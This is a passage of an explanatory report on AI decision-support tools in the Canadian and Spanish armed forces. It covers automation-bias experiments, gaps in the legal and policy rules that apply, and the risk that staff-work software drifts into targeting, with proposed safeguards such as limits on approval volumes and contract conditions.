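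The cadets may also have done better for reasons unrelated to military training. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, little better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but they also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. They were also students, and tired officers weeks into an operation might behave differently.

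The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. Participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, whereas an officer approving a target nomination usually sees the AI's answer first.

This order of events could itself be a remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people think critically about the machine's answer and verify it independently. In the resupply example, the officer could estimate the fuel needed before seeing the agent's figure, and investigate if the two were far apart. But this takes time, and Calian and Cohere are promising speed.

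Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. North's written account of its reasoning could therefore make a bad recommendation more convincing.

Telling people how well a system has been tested also affects their decisions. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. A supplier's unsupported claim might have the same effect, so an armed force should give its staff error rates from its own tests.

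The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested other remedies in earlier experiments with simulated flying tasks. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. Pairs missed as many problems as people working alone. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors. The participants were not military crews, but the results suggest that a second signature on a target nomination may add little protection.

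A more reliable AI system can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Few officers would closely check the hundredth answer from an agent that had been right 99 times in a row.

### Which rules apply

Several sets of rules could govern the work of Calian and Indra, but none guarantees an officer all four conditions of control.

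| Rule | Force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binds Canada and Spain | No specific standard for checking AI advice |
| Canada's defence AI strategy | Government policy | Does not define "in the loop" |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Mandatory for National Defence | Does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces |
| EU AI Act | Binding law in Spain | Exempts purely military systems |
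| NATO's principles | Political commitment | No penalty for breaking them |
| Cohere's usage policy | Condition of using its products | Does not mention military work |

**The law of armed conflict.** Canada and Spain are parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. People keep these duties whatever software they use. Approving a target in 20 seconds when an hour was available would be hard to defend, but "feasible" might mean much less checking for a unit under fire.

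The Protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons and new "means or methods" of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers planning software. If it does not, a system that recommends targets could enter service without the legal review that a new missile would need.

Diplomats have spent years discussing new rules on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on the subject in December 2024, according to Policy Options (2025). In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin (2026) describes Canada's position in the negotiations as "studied ambiguity" and urges the country to support a binding treaty. But even a strong treaty on weapons that attack by themselves might not cover software that only advises a person.

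The *Guiding Principles* in Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy, published by the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces, state that uses involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". For other uses, human involvement should depend on the risk and may be minimal when the risk is low. The strategy does not explain which uses count as involving lethal force. An agent that picks a target is clearly involved in lethal force, but one that plans fuel for the attacking unit may not be.

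DND/CAF promised in *Line of Effort 3*, part of the same strategy, to make AI-assisted decisions traceable and to develop ethics principles and a risk framework. More than two years later, its AI Centre was still "developing and sharing" governance frameworks and guidance, according to DND/CAF's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026). The centre also keeps an inventory of AI projects, which would be a natural place to record how much human control each one has.

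Canada's federal directive on automated decisions covers software that gives an official a summary or a recommendation, even if the official makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. But it applies only to administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. National Defence would have to follow the directive if it used North to shortlist job applicants. The Canadian Armed Forces would not have to follow it when planning a convoy, because legally they are not a department and a convoy plan is not normally an administrative decision.

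The directive also does not cover national security systems or experiments that do not affect real people, though the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can for national security systems. Calian's early trials would probably fall outside it altogether.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. IndraMind also has civilian uses, however. If Spanish border guards used it to detect people, it would probably count as a "high-risk" system. The Act requires that people overseeing such systems can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override them. A border guard could therefore have a stronger legal guarantee of control over IndraMind than an army officer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for systems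 like this.

NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI, which it calls a "baseline for Allies". They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. A review board helps members put the principles into practice, but it cannot punish a country that ignores them. In a multinational exercise, Spain could require an officer to approve each step of a plan while Canada required approval only of the finished plan. Both could reasonably claim to be following NATO's principles.

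Canada has also signed a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which calls for training to reduce automation bias but is not legally binding either.

Cohere last updated its usage policy in November 2024, before its recent defence agreements. The policy prohibits uses that could reasonably be expected to result in death or physical harm, but exempts "backoffice uses" such as summarising documents. Read literally, the policy would allow most maintenance paperwork and forbid target nominations. A ranked list of battle plans would be a harder case, because a bad plan could easily kill people.

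The policy also prohibits "any activities that relate to" producing or selling weapons. TKMS builds submarines and has bought North for staff across the group, so Cohere must either interpret this clause narrowly or have agreed an exception. Customers cannot tell which from the policy. Cohere could clarify this by publishing a separate policy for military customers, with examples of what they may and may not do.

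### Will decision support turn into targeting?

Critics fear that software bought for harmless staff work will gradually be used to choose targets, and that human approval will become a formality. For example, a headquarters might first use an agent to summarise intelligence reports, then to rank the threats in them, and then to suggest which threat to deal with first. If it then asked the agent to match each threat with a weapon, it would have a targeting system without anyone having decided to buy one.

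This is technically plausible because the same language model can do all of these jobs. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, in Iran for intelligence assessments and strike planning through a military platform called Maven, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Nobody has reported that Cohere's models do similar work, but the case shows that this can happen without a supplier building a special targeting model.

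Cohere's case for military AI extends beyond office work. Dave Ferris told a US Senate subcommittee that AI must be central to cyber operations, "both offensive and defensive" (Ferris 2025, *Written Testimony of Dave Ferris*). Indra's command-and-control work is closer to targeting than anything Calian has described, because command systems handle the positions of enemy forces.

Critics also worry about how AI affects the people who remain in charge. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic warn in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that AI may change the "choice architecture" of military decisions, meaning how options reach the person choosing. They ask whether human operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, told Reevely that AI can produce more targets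 than people have time to assess. She said Israeli forces had gone from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day in Gaza.

At that pace, one officer working an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each target. More officers would help, but armed forces buy these tools partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

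The facts about Israel's use of a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza are disputed. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve its targets, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. They think the results reflected how much uncertainty human commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main fault lay in the commanders' rules, and slower software would not have fixed it.

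Defenders of these tools argue that better-informed staff make fewer mistakes. Ferris, who served in the Canadian Armed Forces for nearly 17 years, told the senators that people and machines working together "consistently" do better than either alone. He gave no figures, and the CAE and Dstl experiment found no such improvement. West says people she knows in the Canadian forces want AI to help them fight more efficiently and so kill fewer innocent people, but she doubts that current systems can do this in areas full of civilians.

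Refusing useful advice can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. Marijan acknowledges in *Trust by Design?* that governance has to balance the dangers of trusting AI too much against the benefits lost by using it too little.

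Both sides could be right about accuracy, because often one is measuring the error rate and the other the number of errors. Suppose a staff without AI approves 100 targets a year and 10 per cent are wrong. With AI, only 2 per cent are wrong, but the staff approves 100 a day. The error rate has fallen by four-fifths, yet the number of wrong targets has risen from 10 a year to 730. A defence ministry that wants to protect civilians therefore has to limit how many targets its staff approve, as well as test the software's accuracy.

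It should also measure how many of the system's mistakes officers catch. If tests show that a system is wrong five times in 100, but officers reject only one recommendation in 200, they are approving at least nine in ten of its mistakes. Armed forces need good records to make this comparison, and some do not keep them. The British defence ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check what the AI produces, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

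A contract could make drift into new uses harder by listing the permitted uses and setting conditions for adding others. For example, it could require a new test, a legal review and a senior official's signature before anyone connected targeting data to an agent approved for maintenance and training. On a closed network, the customer would have to keep the records and let an independent inspector read them.
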